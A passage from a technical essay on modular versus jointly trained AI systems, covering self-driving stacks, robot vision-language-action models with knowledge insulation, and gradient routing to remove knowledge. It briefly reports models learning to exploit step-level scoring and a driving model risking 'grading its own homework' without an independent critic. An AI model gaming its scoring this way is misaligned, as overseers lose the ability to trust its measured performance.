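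Even the single-step methods pass only if the sequence of decisions contains no cycles. If an agent reaches the same state twice, the best estimate at that state enters two updates and links them. Chang and colleagues treat cycles as special cases, but an agent wandering around a building will often return to the same corridor. Deep Q-networks, a well-known single-step method, also fail, because all their action estimates share one network.

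Chang and colleagues tested whether modularity helps by training agents on a task that required three correct decisions in a row, then changing only the last one. In their modular method, each action has its own network, which bids its estimate of future reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest bid. This method adapted to the change 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, though both had learned the original task at a similar speed. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also adapted more slowly than the modular method. It unlearned the first two decisions, which were still correct, and then had to relearn them.

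In another test, the agents learned one task, then a second that required different actions, and then returned to the first. On the return, the modular method was again more than ten times as efficient as PPO. But this time PPO with separate networks did about as well as the modular method, so separate parameters were enough to prevent forgetting. Both tests used very small tasks, and the 13.9-fold gain was the largest from any of the nine changes tested.

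Chang's condition differs from gradient isolation. The modular method updates each bid using the next one, so a final reward gradually reaches earlier decisions through later ones. If we count the bidders as modules, this is cross-module credit, at L3 on Borotschnig's scale. Credit can therefore pass between modules without making them change together in a single update, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the modules still come to depend on each other over many updates.

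### Do jointly trained modules divide the work?

The modules discussed so far each had a job before training began. Developers sometimes let several similar modules compete to handle each input instead, hoping that joint training will assign the jobs. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested whether this happens in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, using about 20,000 small models.

Each task had between 2 and 32 rules. With two rules, a system might receive the numbers 1 and 2 and a signal indicating whether to add or multiply them. The modular systems had exactly one module per rule, so ideally each module would learn one rule. The output was a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, and the systems learned both the modules and the weights end to end.

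The researchers compared four designs: a single network, a modular system that weighted its modules based on the whole input, one that weighted them based on the rule signal alone, and one whose weights they fixed so that each rule always went to its own module. The fixed assignment performed best most often, which shows that a clean division of labour is useful. But the modular systems that had to learn this division did not find it, and on average they beat the single network only slightly.

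Some modules handled several rules while others were barely used, which Mittal and colleagues call collapse. One of their measures of collapse is 1 − R · p, where R is the number of modules and p is the least-used module's share of the work. With four modules, the score is 0 if the work is split evenly, 0.6 if the least-used module does 10% of it, and 1 if that module does none. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when specialisation would have helped most. Using only the rule signal to choose the weights helped a little.

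Mittal and colleagues used artificial data and did not tune the training settings for each design. They suggest that extra pressure to share the work evenly, which some large language models with many expert modules already use, might reduce collapse. However, modules can share work evenly without specialising, as modules with random weights would.

### What remains after freezing

Freezing the weights stops further drift but keeps whatever dependence has already formed. If we freeze the jointly trained example at a = 0.169 and b = 2.963, no gradient crosses the boundary and the system is at L0, but installing a correct B still reduces the output from 1 to 0.34. Borotschnig warns about such residual dependencies, based on an argument rather than an experiment. Koh's arthritis model is a real example. Its error rose when the researchers corrected its concepts, even though its weights were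 no longer changing.

The dependence is sometimes weaker. CoRAG's jointly trained generator worked well with the original reranker, probably because a reranker can only select and reorder ordinary documents. It doesn't pass on continuous values that joint training could turn into a code that only these two modules share.

Mahinpei's digit system had a similar dependence, although its modules trained one at a time, with no gradient passing between them. Replacing its first module with a perfect one, which always outputs exactly 0 for "is it a four?" and "is it a five?", would reduce the system's accuracy from 69% to 50%, even though the new module would meet the specification better.

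## Which incentives pull systems towards end-to-end training?

Developers keep choosing joint training even though modules trained together can be hard to correct or replace. Borotschnig expects the pressure for more capability to push systems up his scale. Some of the incentives behind that pressure favour sending gradients across interfaces, while others favour fewer modules or more frequent retraining. Self-driving cars are the best case to study, because their developers began with clearly separated modules and now argue in public about how much separation to keep.

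### Perception, prediction and planning

A conventional self-driving system works in stages. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist". Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path that avoids those places, and control turns the path into steering and braking. An engineer can check what passes between the stages. If the car brakes for no reason, the object list may show an obstacle that was never there.

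In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the safety expert Philip Koopman explains to Yoshida that an end-to-end system feeds all the raw sensor data into one large learned model, which outputs driving decisions.

Developers can also keep the stages but train them together. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) name joint optimisation of features for perception and planning as an advantage over modular pipelines. UniAD, a research system from the same period, is the best-known example. Its separate components for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning passed each other learned vectors as well as readable results. Its developers trained tracking and mapping first, then the whole network, with a loss for each task alongside the loss on the final plan. An error in the plan could therefore change what perception extracted from an image. Both designs are at L4 on Borotschnig's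 scale, although only this one still has recognisable modules.

### Local losses that miss the goal

One reason to train a perception module on planning errors is that a local loss may not measure what matters for driving. Suppose two versions of the module each miss one pedestrian in a hundred. The first misses people standing behind fences, and the second misses people about to step off the kerb. A local loss that counts every miss equally gives both versions the same score, but a loss on the final plan can penalise the second more, because the people at the kerb change what the car should do. Engineers could give those people extra weight in the local loss, but they would have to anticipate every such distinction.

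Planning has a similar problem, because it is hard to write down what good driving is. Ashok Elluswamy leads the AI team at Tesla, which trains a single network to drive its cars. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) shows a car approaching a giant puddle. Driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which a rule would normally forbid, but the car detects that the lane is empty and goes around. In another clip, a car waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road. Elluswamy argues that nobody could write rules for all these judgements, but a network can learn them from data.

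A company chose these clips for a talk, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how reliable it is. They are also better evidence for using a learned planner than for joint training. A planner could learn from human drivers to avoid puddles while the perception module stayed frozen, as long as that module's output included puddles.

### What an interface leaves out

A better planner can't make up for a perception module that has no category for puddles. Elluswamy calls the boundaries between stages "artificial bottlenecks" that are convenient for developers but limit how well the system can drive. In a transcript from CEO Interviews, he adds that critical information can be lost between perception and planning, and that it is very hard to carry uncertainty through the whole system.

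Suppose a perception module assigns a 99% probability to an object in the road being a plastic bag and 1% to it being a child. If braking unnecessarily has a penalty of 1 and hitting a child has a penalty of 10,000, driving on has an expected penalty of 100, so the car should brake. But if the module passes on only the most likely label, "plastic bag", the planner has no basis for braking.

Passing on the probability would fix this without joint training. Elluswamy accepts that developers can do so, but doubts that it works well in practice. One difficulty is that errors are correlated. If perception has misjudged an object's distance, it has probably misjudged its speed too, and separate probabilities for distance and speed don't capture that correlation. A learned vector can, even if nobody has identified the correlation.

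A narrow interface also has an advantage, which Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, explains in its investor slides as a trade-off between bias and variance. A system has high bias if it is too simple to capture the world's complexity, and high variance if it fits its training data so closely that it fails on new cases. Dividing the task into sensing, planning and acting adds bias but can reduce variance. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, has a commercial interest in modules, but he also has a theoretical case for them, having co-written the earlier argument that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples.

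Elluswamy's own example shows why variance is a concern. With seven cameras and 30 seconds of history, a network might receive about two billion tokens and produce only two, one for steering and one for acceleration. It could easily learn a false connection, such as braking because branches are moving. Tesla's main answer is to collect more data.

### Labels that come free

Training perception separately requires people or programs to label objects in a huge number of images. The final output is cheaper to label, because every recorded trip already includes the driver's steering and braking. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy said Tesla's cars can provide the equivalent of 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. A company with that much data on the final output has a strong reason to train on it.

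The saving is only partial, however. Tesla also trains its network to detect vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, and those outputs need their own labels. Intermediate labels are also becoming cheaper. Waymo, for example, uses automatic labelling to sort the data from its robotaxis.

### One training run instead of many

Maintaining many models is also a burden. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an early period when the industry used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. Waymo calls the result "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes unmaintainable at scale. The company now uses fewer, larger models, which can also make better use of more data and computing power.

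Elluswamy describes a similar problem as "whack-a-mole", in which fixing one behaviour breaks another. Separately trained modules are prone to this too, since a planner that has adapted to one perception module's errors may get worse when a more accurate module replaces that one. Training all the modules at once on all the data avoids updating them one after another.

But developers still have to test the whole system each time they retrain a single network, because any retraining can change any behaviour. Elluswamy accepts that they need good evaluation to catch new faults before release. Reducing the number of models is also a separate decision from sending gradients between the ones that remain. A company could merge ten perception models into one and still train it separately from the planner.

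### What the driving companies built

Most of what we know about these systems comes from the companies themselves. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and Elluswamy's talk give the most detail. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) and NVIDIA's description of its DRIVE AV software outline two other mixed designs.

| Company | What it trains end to end | What it adds or keeps separate | On the road |
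|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A driving model, with gradients passing between its components | A layer that checks each path the model proposes | More than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026 |
| Tesla | One network from sensors to steering and acceleration | A second copy of the network on another chip | Driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas; software in 1.3 million vehicles by June 2026 |
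| Mobileye | Some parts of the system | Purpose-built parts and formal safety rules | Plans to remove safety drivers from Volkswagen's MOIA robotaxis in 2026 |
| Nvidia | A stack that does the main driving | A parallel classical stack for safety | Mercedes-Benz CLA |

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies whose networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says Waymo found that purely end-to-end designs were not safe enough for a service of its size.

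Waymo's model nonetheless supports end-to-end backpropagation, and its components pass each other learned vectors, so Waymo and Tesla are both at L4 in training. They differ more in how their systems operate on the road. Waymo's model also produces a structured description of objects and road features, and a validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer can stop the car from following a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

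Tesla's network produces readable outputs too, including explanations in ordinary language, which engineers use to diagnose the car's mistakes. But a network can report a red light correctly and still accelerate, because its decision may not depend on the report. The second copy of the network protects against a broken chip, but much less against a mistake that both copies have learned.

The safety figures don't show which design is better. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but Waymo's own model supports joint training, so this record isn't evidence against it. Elluswamy claims that driving with Tesla's software is twice as safe as driving manually, based on over 10 billion miles. A person supervised most of those miles and could take over, so the figure measures the safety of the software and the person together.

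Outside evidence is scarce. NVIDIA points out that the Mercedes CLA won a top award from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety programme, but such ratings cover the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash. The companies also use different sensors and drive in different places, so even reliable crash statistics wouldn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The companies' motives also affect how we should read their statements. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, links Waymo's account of its design to an effort to rebuild trust after its cars killed pets.

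### How agents absorbed their modules

In driving, joint training mostly kept the stages and changed how they learn. Language-model agents have gone further, because the modules themselves are disappearing into the model. In the pipeline design that Sang and colleagues describe, an agent's action is a = f(π), where π is the language model's own way of choosing what to do and f is the program that developers wrote around it. In the "model-native" design, f drops out and the agent's behaviour is just π. They trace this change through several functions:

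| Function | Outside the model | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A symbolic planner, or a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning |
| Tool use | A program that repeatedly prompts the model for a thought and an action | OpenAI's o3, which learned when and how to call tools |
| Short-term memory | A program that summarises long conversations | MemAct, which learned when to store or retrieve parts of its context |
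| Long-term memory | A database that the program searches | MemoryLLM, which updates a set of memory vectors as it runs |

The cost of labels matters more here than in driving. People can easily label the objects in a photograph, but writing a research report involves searching, reading and changing direction many times, and writing out thousands of ideal examples step by step would be too expensive. Internet text seldom contains such examples. Scoring individual steps is an alternative, but Sang and colleagues report that it is often unclear whether a step is correct, that automatic labels are noisy, and that models learn to exploit the scoring. Checking only the final answer avoids these problems, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often do it.

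Benchmarks such as BrowseComp and SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, add to this incentive. Any task that can be checked automatically can serve as both a training environment and a test, and Sang and colleagues present a base model, a learning algorithm and such a task as the standard recipe. Because these tests score only the final result, developers who want a high score have little reason to preserve a planner that works with other models or a memory that people can inspect.

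Sang and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe has weaknesses. On the open web, rewarding the right answer can reinforce a false connection that happened to lead to it. A market analysis has no single right answer to check. Many practitioners still describe a working agent as "90% engineering, 10% intelligence", with the model as one component among many.

The survey forecasts that the shift will continue through 2027 and that the surrounding software will concentrate on services such as identity checks and monitoring. It doesn't include an experiment in which the same agent is built both ways. Its examples show where researchers are putting their effort, but the measured gains from joint training in retrieval and memory systems are often small.

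A system's level depends on how we divide it into modules, so merging the planner, tools and memory into one model can also make L4 training look like L2.

### Learning from one release to the next

All these systems could still have frozen weights once deployed. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) consider that a serious defect. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, they write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment. A larger training set cannot solve the problem, because real situations differ from the training data, new rare cases keep appearing, and the world keeps changing. People have to notice that a model no longer fits its surroundings, collect new data and rebuild it.

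They compare today's practice to an assembly line, where engineers train a model's components one after another, each with its own data and loss. Their alternative has three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides what to learn from and when. Systems A and B make up for each other's weaknesses. Observation gives compact descriptions of the world but doesn't show what an action will cause, while trial and error shows this but needs a great many attempts.

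Under this proposal, the agent would keep learning while in use, and a slower process modelled on evolution would tune System M together with the starting states of A and B. A single measure of success would then shape all three, which puts the proposal well above L2. Dupoux and colleagues offer this as a roadmap, so it shows what some prominent researchers want to build but not that the design works.

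In a sense, though, deployed systems already learn from experience. Let θₙ be the weights of release n, and Dₙ the data that people collect while it is in use. The next release is then

θₙ₊₁ = Train(θₙ, Dₙ)

No weight changes while release n is on the road. But Dₙ depends on what that release did, including its mistakes, and Dₙ shapes the weights that follow. Waymo describes such a loop:

1. A model called the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving.
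2. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them.
3. The new Driver repeats the situations in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version if it passes a safety review.

Tesla does something similar. Elluswamy shows a clip in which a car came too close to someone walking a dog at night and the driver took over. Engineers replayed the scene in a simulator with newer software, and the car left the person more room.

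Each of these cars is at L0 while it drives. Over several releases, though, the fleet and the company form a system that learns from how well the whole car performs. With joint training, a single harsh stop can change perception as well as planning. Borotschnig's contract rules this out by forbidding developers to train modules on logs of earlier episodes.

The loop also depends on the Critic evaluating the Driver well. Waymo warns that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the Driver, the Critic and the simulator from the same underlying model, so all three could miss the same problem.

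One obstacle to letting each car learn as it drives is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Columbia Engineering's *What AI Still Doesn't Know* describes today's models as snapshots for this reason. A car that kept changing would also soon differ from the version its makers had tested.

### What pulls the other way

Testing is probably the main reason to keep some modules separate in a self-driving car. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles amount to about 6.7 million hours, a fifteenth of those 100 million hours. No company could demonstrate such a low rate for each new version just by driving it.

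Separate parts can avoid this problem. Suppose a driving model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and a checker misses one dangerous path in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million hours, and developers can test each part against a much easier target. But if 1% of the dangerous paths come from something that both parts fail to detect, at least one gets through every million hours, a hundred times as often.

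Waymo calls its checker independent, but the company's jointly trained model also produces signals for validating paths. Waymo doesn't explain how much the two share, so we can't tell how independent their failures are. NVIDIA instead runs a complete classical stack in parallel with the learned one. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mobileye's slower, language-based model can make the car more cautious or less willing to overtake, but it gives no steering or braking commands.

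Ownership is another obstacle. Nvidia released its Alpamayo driving model openly, and Schweiger (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*, expects carmakers to combine it with perception from one supplier and control from another. Training the three together would require the suppliers to share their models, or at least exchange gradients. If a carmaker later replaced one supplier, the remaining parts might have adapted to the old supplier's model.

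Joint training also makes credit assignment noisier, which is why several groups train only an agent's planner. Sang and colleagues add that when more than one agent is learning, each faces conditions that shift as the others change, so an action that was right early in training can become wrong later. Some modules, such as a calculator, have nothing to gain from joint training because they have no weights to adjust and are already exact.

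Finally, separate modules can be cheaper to run and update. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) found that a small language model solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the models needed for the rest cost up to a hundred times as much per question. Suppose a system tries the small model first, at a cost of 1, and uses a large one, at a cost of 100, only when the first answer is wrong. The average cost is 1 + 0.22 · 100 = 23, compared with 100 for always using the large model. A real system will sometimes misjudge whether the first answer was right, so it will save less or make more mistakes.

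Across three case studies, Gravara and colleagues' combined systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single large models, while cutting costs by up to 71% and response times by up to 60%. Developers can also add documents to such a system or revise its safety filters without retraining a model. These results support using several models, but they don't show whether the same models would do better if they were trained together.

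Sifakis believes that these pressures are gradually moving autonomous systems from monolithic end-to-end designs to modular ones. He gives no figures for this trend, and he is proposing a modular design himself. He also writes that the car industry adopted end-to-end systems very early, whereas Waymo says it started with many specialised models and merged them later. The mixed designs at Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia support the narrower claim that companies want something separate to limit what a learned driver can do. Such a limit is compatible with joint training, since Waymo's checker can reject a path from a model whose components were all trained together.

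## How can modules be kept apart while the whole system still learns?

A checker like Waymo's can reject a bad path, but it doesn't keep the modules that produced it separate. To do that, developers have to control which losses change which parameters during training. Blocking a loss from a module also removes a signal the module might have needed, so a workable method has to replace that signal. The best-documented attempt is in robotics, because several groups there have trained the same architecture with and without blocking the loss.

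### Adding an action module to a vision-language model

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and teach it to move a robot arm. The simplest way is to turn movements into tokens, so that the model produces them as it produces words, but this is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, which limits it to roughly 1.3 decisions a second.

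Physical Intelligence, the robotics company where Driess and colleagues work, had avoided this problem in an earlier model, π0, by adding a second module called the action expert. The action expert has about 300 million parameters and takes as input the internal activity of the backbone, a much larger vision-language model. Adding it raised the rate to 10 decisions a second.

The action expert learns by flow matching. Training mixes the correct movement a with random noise ω, and the expert learns to predict the difference ω − a. Suppose the correct value for one joint is 0.8, the noise is −0.4, and the mixture is a quarter movement and three quarters noise. The expert receives 0.25 · 0.8 + 0.75 · (−0.4) = −0.1 and should predict −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. In use, it starts from pure noise and reaches a movement by taking several steps in the direction opposite to its predictions.

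The expert's random starting weights are the problem. In the two-module example, the gradient reaching A was error · b · x. If b starts at a random value, the first corrections to A adapt it to that value, and if b has the wrong sign, they push a away from its correct setting. Driess and colleagues think the same thing happens to the backbone and that it then loses some of its ability to follow language. In one of their clips, π0 was told to clear away a spoon but picked up a piece of trash.

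### Where the barrier goes

The backbone and the action expert meet only in the attention layers. In attention, every token has a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by the other tokens' keys gives scores, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the average of the values with those weights. Backbone tokens attend only to each other. The expert's tokens attend to both groups, and Driess and colleagues put a stop-gradient, sg, on everything they read from the backbone:

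(P_ab, P_aa) = softmax(Q_a · sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a · K_aᵀ)

E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, with b for the backbone and a for the action expert. P_ab holds the weights the expert gives to the backbone's tokens, P_aa holds the weights it gives to its own, and E_a is what it takes away from the layer. (The formula leaves out the mask that hides some tokens from others.)

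The method needs stop-gradients on both the backbone's keys and its values, because keys affect the attention weights and the output is the weighted average of the values. Suppose the expert attends to one backbone token with value 4 and one of its own tokens with value 2, and their scores are equal. The weights are ½ each and the result is 3. If the loss rises one-for-one with this result, the gradient on the backbone's value is ½. The gradient on the backbone token's score is ½ · ½ · (4 − 2) = ½, so blocking only the values would still let a gradient reach the backbone through the key. With both blocked, the result is still 3, but no gradient from the expert's loss reaches the backbone.

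### Why the backbone needs a loss of its own

Driess and colleagues call this barrier sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Training on web questions does little to make a model represent the exact position of a drawer handle, and the barrier prevents the expert's errors from training it to do so. Jaderberg's digit-counting network failed for the same reason, since its own loss did not require it to distinguish a 3 from a 5.

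Knowledge insulation, as they call the full method, therefore brings the action tokens back as a training exercise. A tokeniser called FAST compresses each movement into a short series of tokens, and the backbone learns to predict them. It also keeps training on ordinary questions about images, which helps it to retain what it knew. The total loss is

L = −Σ log p(next token) + α · ‖ω − a − f(noisy a)‖²

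where f is the expert's prediction. The first term trains only the backbone and the second only the expert, so developers can simply set α to 1 without worrying that one loss will drown out the other. The attention mask also hides the action tokens from the expert, which could otherwise copy the answer. Once training is over, the robot uses only the expert's output.

On Borotschnig's scale, this is L2. Both modules learn from the same recorded movements, but neither learns from the other's errors.

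### Insulated, joint or frozen?

Driess and colleagues tested the method on real robots with ten attempts per task. In one task, a two-armed robot folded a shirt. In another, a single arm in an unfamiliar room had to open a drawer, put objects into it and close it. The published charts do not print most of the scores, but Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) gives p-values for the comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good.

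| Insulation compared with | Shirt folding | Items in drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training: the same losses, no barrier | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| Action tokens only, no expert | 0.782 | 0.030 |
| π0: expert's loss only, no barrier | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Frozen backbone | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The evidence against freezing is strong, since the robot scored 0% on shirt folding with a frozen backbone. The evidence for the barrier itself is much weaker. Only one of the two comparisons with joint training passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and its p-value of 0.049 means little given so many comparisons and only ten attempts each.

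Other results also favor the insulated model. In a table-clearing task, the jointly trained model did well when it learned from one type of robot but completed less of the task when it learned from many. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. The model that used only tokens learned as fast as the insulated model but took twice as long to clear the table. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, both ±0.09, so the difference could be chance. Training on both kinds of action requires about 20% more computation.

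Insulation also helped less when the model kept training on web data. Blocking the gradient clearly improved the robot's handling of unfamiliar objects when training included no web data, but when web data was included, the jointly trained model could also follow instructions well. Both methods protect what the backbone already knows, so a model that uses one gains less from the other.

### How other developers have used it

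Physical Intelligence used the method in later models, including π0.6 and a version of π0.5 (*Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, 2026). Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats insulation as a refinement that works across the different ways of producing actions. In *LabVLA* (2026), Ren, Liu and colleagues used it for a model that carries out laboratory procedures in simulation. They first trained the backbone on action tokens and then attached the expert behind a stop-gradient, but they do not seem to have tested the stop-gradient separately.

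*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and Hugging Face, tested insulation by training a two-armed robot with and without it, and with and without an extra loss for predicting the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". Each version made 150 attempts over six tasks.

| | Without insulation | With insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Without subtask training | 17.3% | 26.0% |
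| With subtask training | 24.7% | 28.0% |

Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 5, and neither the 8.7-point gain nor the 3.3-point gain is conclusive. On sorting tools, which the training data did not include, insulation raised success from 12% to 28% when combined with subtask training, but on folding a towel it lowered success from 44% to 32%. The overall gain may be smaller with subtask training for the same reason it is smaller with web data, since predicting subtasks also gives the backbone practice with language.

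The clearest support comes from *Wiring Matters* (2026), which added a different kind of module, an affordance head that predicts where a robot can usefully act on an object. In simulated tasks, the model succeeded 96.2% of the time with a stop-gradient behind the head and 85.5% without one, which was 7.6 points lower than the same model with no head. Without the stop-gradient, the robot could still handle objects, but it was worse at working out which one the instruction meant.

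### Evidence against the barrier

The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, reaches the opposite conclusion from Driess and colleagues. The company trained four versions of a model for 70,000 steps and tested them on five real-robot tasks. The training data for all four also included images and text.

| Training | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| Action tokens and expert's loss, no barrier | 57.0% |
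| Barrier first, then removed | 49.6% |
| Expert's loss only, no barrier | 36.6% |
| Action tokens and expert's loss, with barrier | 31.9% |

The insulated version did worst on every task, although it was marginally the best at answering questions about images. This is surprising because, after the early stage of training, the expert's loss supplied only about 5% of the change to the backbone. The developers conclude that this small share still matters for precise movement. The version that removed the barrier partway through recovered most of the lost performance, which counts against the alternative explanation that the share was larger early on, when it may have mattered most. Their tokeniser and version of the flow loss differ from those of Driess and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement.

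If the expert's random weights cause the damage, another remedy is to train the expert first. *APT* (2026) teaches the expert to predict movements from images alone before connecting it to language. The table shows average success over four simulated sets of pick-and-place tasks, three of which involve unfamiliar objects, containers or surroundings.

| | Barrier | No barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Expert starts from random weights | 57% | 61% |
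| Expert trained first | 80.5% | 83% |

Preparing the expert made a difference of more than 20 points, while the barrier made almost none. But these insulated versions had no action-token loss and did not fine-tune the backbone, so they are closer to a frozen backbone than to the method of Driess and colleagues. The result shows that gradients from a prepared expert can safely reach the backbone, but not that full knowledge insulation is unnecessary. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also describes a final model whose action loss updates the backbone.

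### Separating the barrier from the tokens

Driess and colleagues never tried the barrier without action tokens, so we cannot tell from their experiments how much each contributes. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, trained models with and without each, in all four combinations. They used a driving model based on Nvidia's Alpamayo and two robot-arm models, MolmoAct2 and their own reconstruction of π0.5. Driving scores are the share of a simulated route completed, and robot scores are the share of each task's steps completed in simulation.

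| Test | Tokens, barrier | Tokens, no barrier | No tokens, barrier | No tokens, no barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| π0.5 reconstruction | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

The third column has the worst result in every row, consistent with the "if and only if" claim. Without the expert's gradient or action tokens, the backbone gets no direct training signal to represent what the robot needs. In driving, the tokens and the gradient each raised the score by about the same amount, which suggests that one can partly replace the other.

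The second column is less favourable to insulation. Even with tokens, removing the barrier helped in all three models. But it made little difference when Hancock and colleagues compared predicted paths with recorded ones, a test in which the car's mistakes did not affect what happened next. Without tokens, removing the barrier cut the error in those predictions by about a quarter.

The order of training also matters. When the driving backbone learned from action tokens for 100,000 steps before the expert was added, the car completed 64.8% of its route with the gradient barrier and 64.6% without it. Physical Intelligence trained the original π0.5 in a similar order. After this preparation, insulating the backbone seems to make almost no difference, at least in this test, although the best overall result came from training everything together from the start.

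Insulation also did not consistently preserve the backbone's use of language. With action tokens and training from the start, 64.7% of the insulated model's explanations of its driving passed an automatic check, compared with 64.9% without insulation. But in the versions trained in stages with action tokens, removing the insulation led to more collisions that were the car's fault, which route progress does not show.

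These results come only from simulation, with one training run per combination. The released versions of π0.5 and MolmoAct2, both insulated, scored 40.0% and 32.9% on the same robot tasks, well above the reconstructions with the same settings. They had different training histories, and π0.5 was trained on far more robot data. So the condition Driess and colleagues attached to the barrier has held up well, but their claim that the barrier improves performance has not.

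Besides performance, a developer who wants separate modules also cares whether each one can be replaced on its own. An insulated backbone does not depend on its expert, so the developer can discard the expert and train another without changing the backbone. But a new backbone would require a new expert, because the expert takes the backbone's keys and values as input at every layer, and nobody has specified what those numbers should mean.

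### Routing gradients by training example

Knowledge insulation blocks the same gradients for every training example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the barrier depend on the example. A developer labels some of the data and chooses a mask for each label, which decides which parameters that data may change:

new θ = θ − η · m(x) · ∂L/∂θ

For each parameter, m(x) is 1 if example x may update it and 0 if not, though values in between are possible. Developers can also mask a unit's output, which blocks the gradient from flowing back through that unit. The forward pass stays the same, so every part of the network can still contribute to every answer.

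One of their experiments used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. This one compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. Gradients from images of the digits 0 to 4 passed back through only one half of the code, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 through only the other half. When the researchers trained a new decoder on one half, it could reconstruct only the digits assigned to that half. An ordinary autoencoder would have spread information about all ten digits across the whole code.

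The main use of gradient routing so far is removing knowledge. If all the text on a dangerous subject updates only one region of a language model, developers can delete that region after training. Filtering out the text before training would be simpler, but some of it will be unlabelled and get through. Cloud and colleagues found that routing can still work with incomplete labels, an effect they call absorption. Once a region specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to activate it and train it further.

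In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They trained a model on English Wikipedia, sent the gradients from biology articles to dedicated parameters, and then removed those parameters. When some labels were wrong, this gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than data filtering or the earlier form of routing. Restoring the lost knowledge through further training on biology also took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

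The model loses some general ability because the masks prevent part of the data from improving part of the network, and because deleting a region also deletes any useful knowledge stored there. Knowledge of related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry in this case, is most at risk.

Gradient routing lets a developer remove a region of the network and know roughly what will be lost with it. The region doesn't have to be replaceable. Modules are not isolated in the sense used so far, because the loss still comes from the whole network's output and a gradient on its way to one region passes through the weights of others.

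### Training experts apart and combining them

Another approach trains the modules separately and combines them only afterwards. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model designed for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. It is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several interchangeable blocks and a router sets how much each one contributes for a given token.

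1. The developers train a model on public data and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a new expert beside the public one, freezes everything the public model contained, and trains the new expert on private data.
3. The owner also trains a vector that represents the new expert in the router. It starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it already points towards the right kind of text.
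4. The developers put all the experts into one model and stack their vectors to form the router. No joint training follows.

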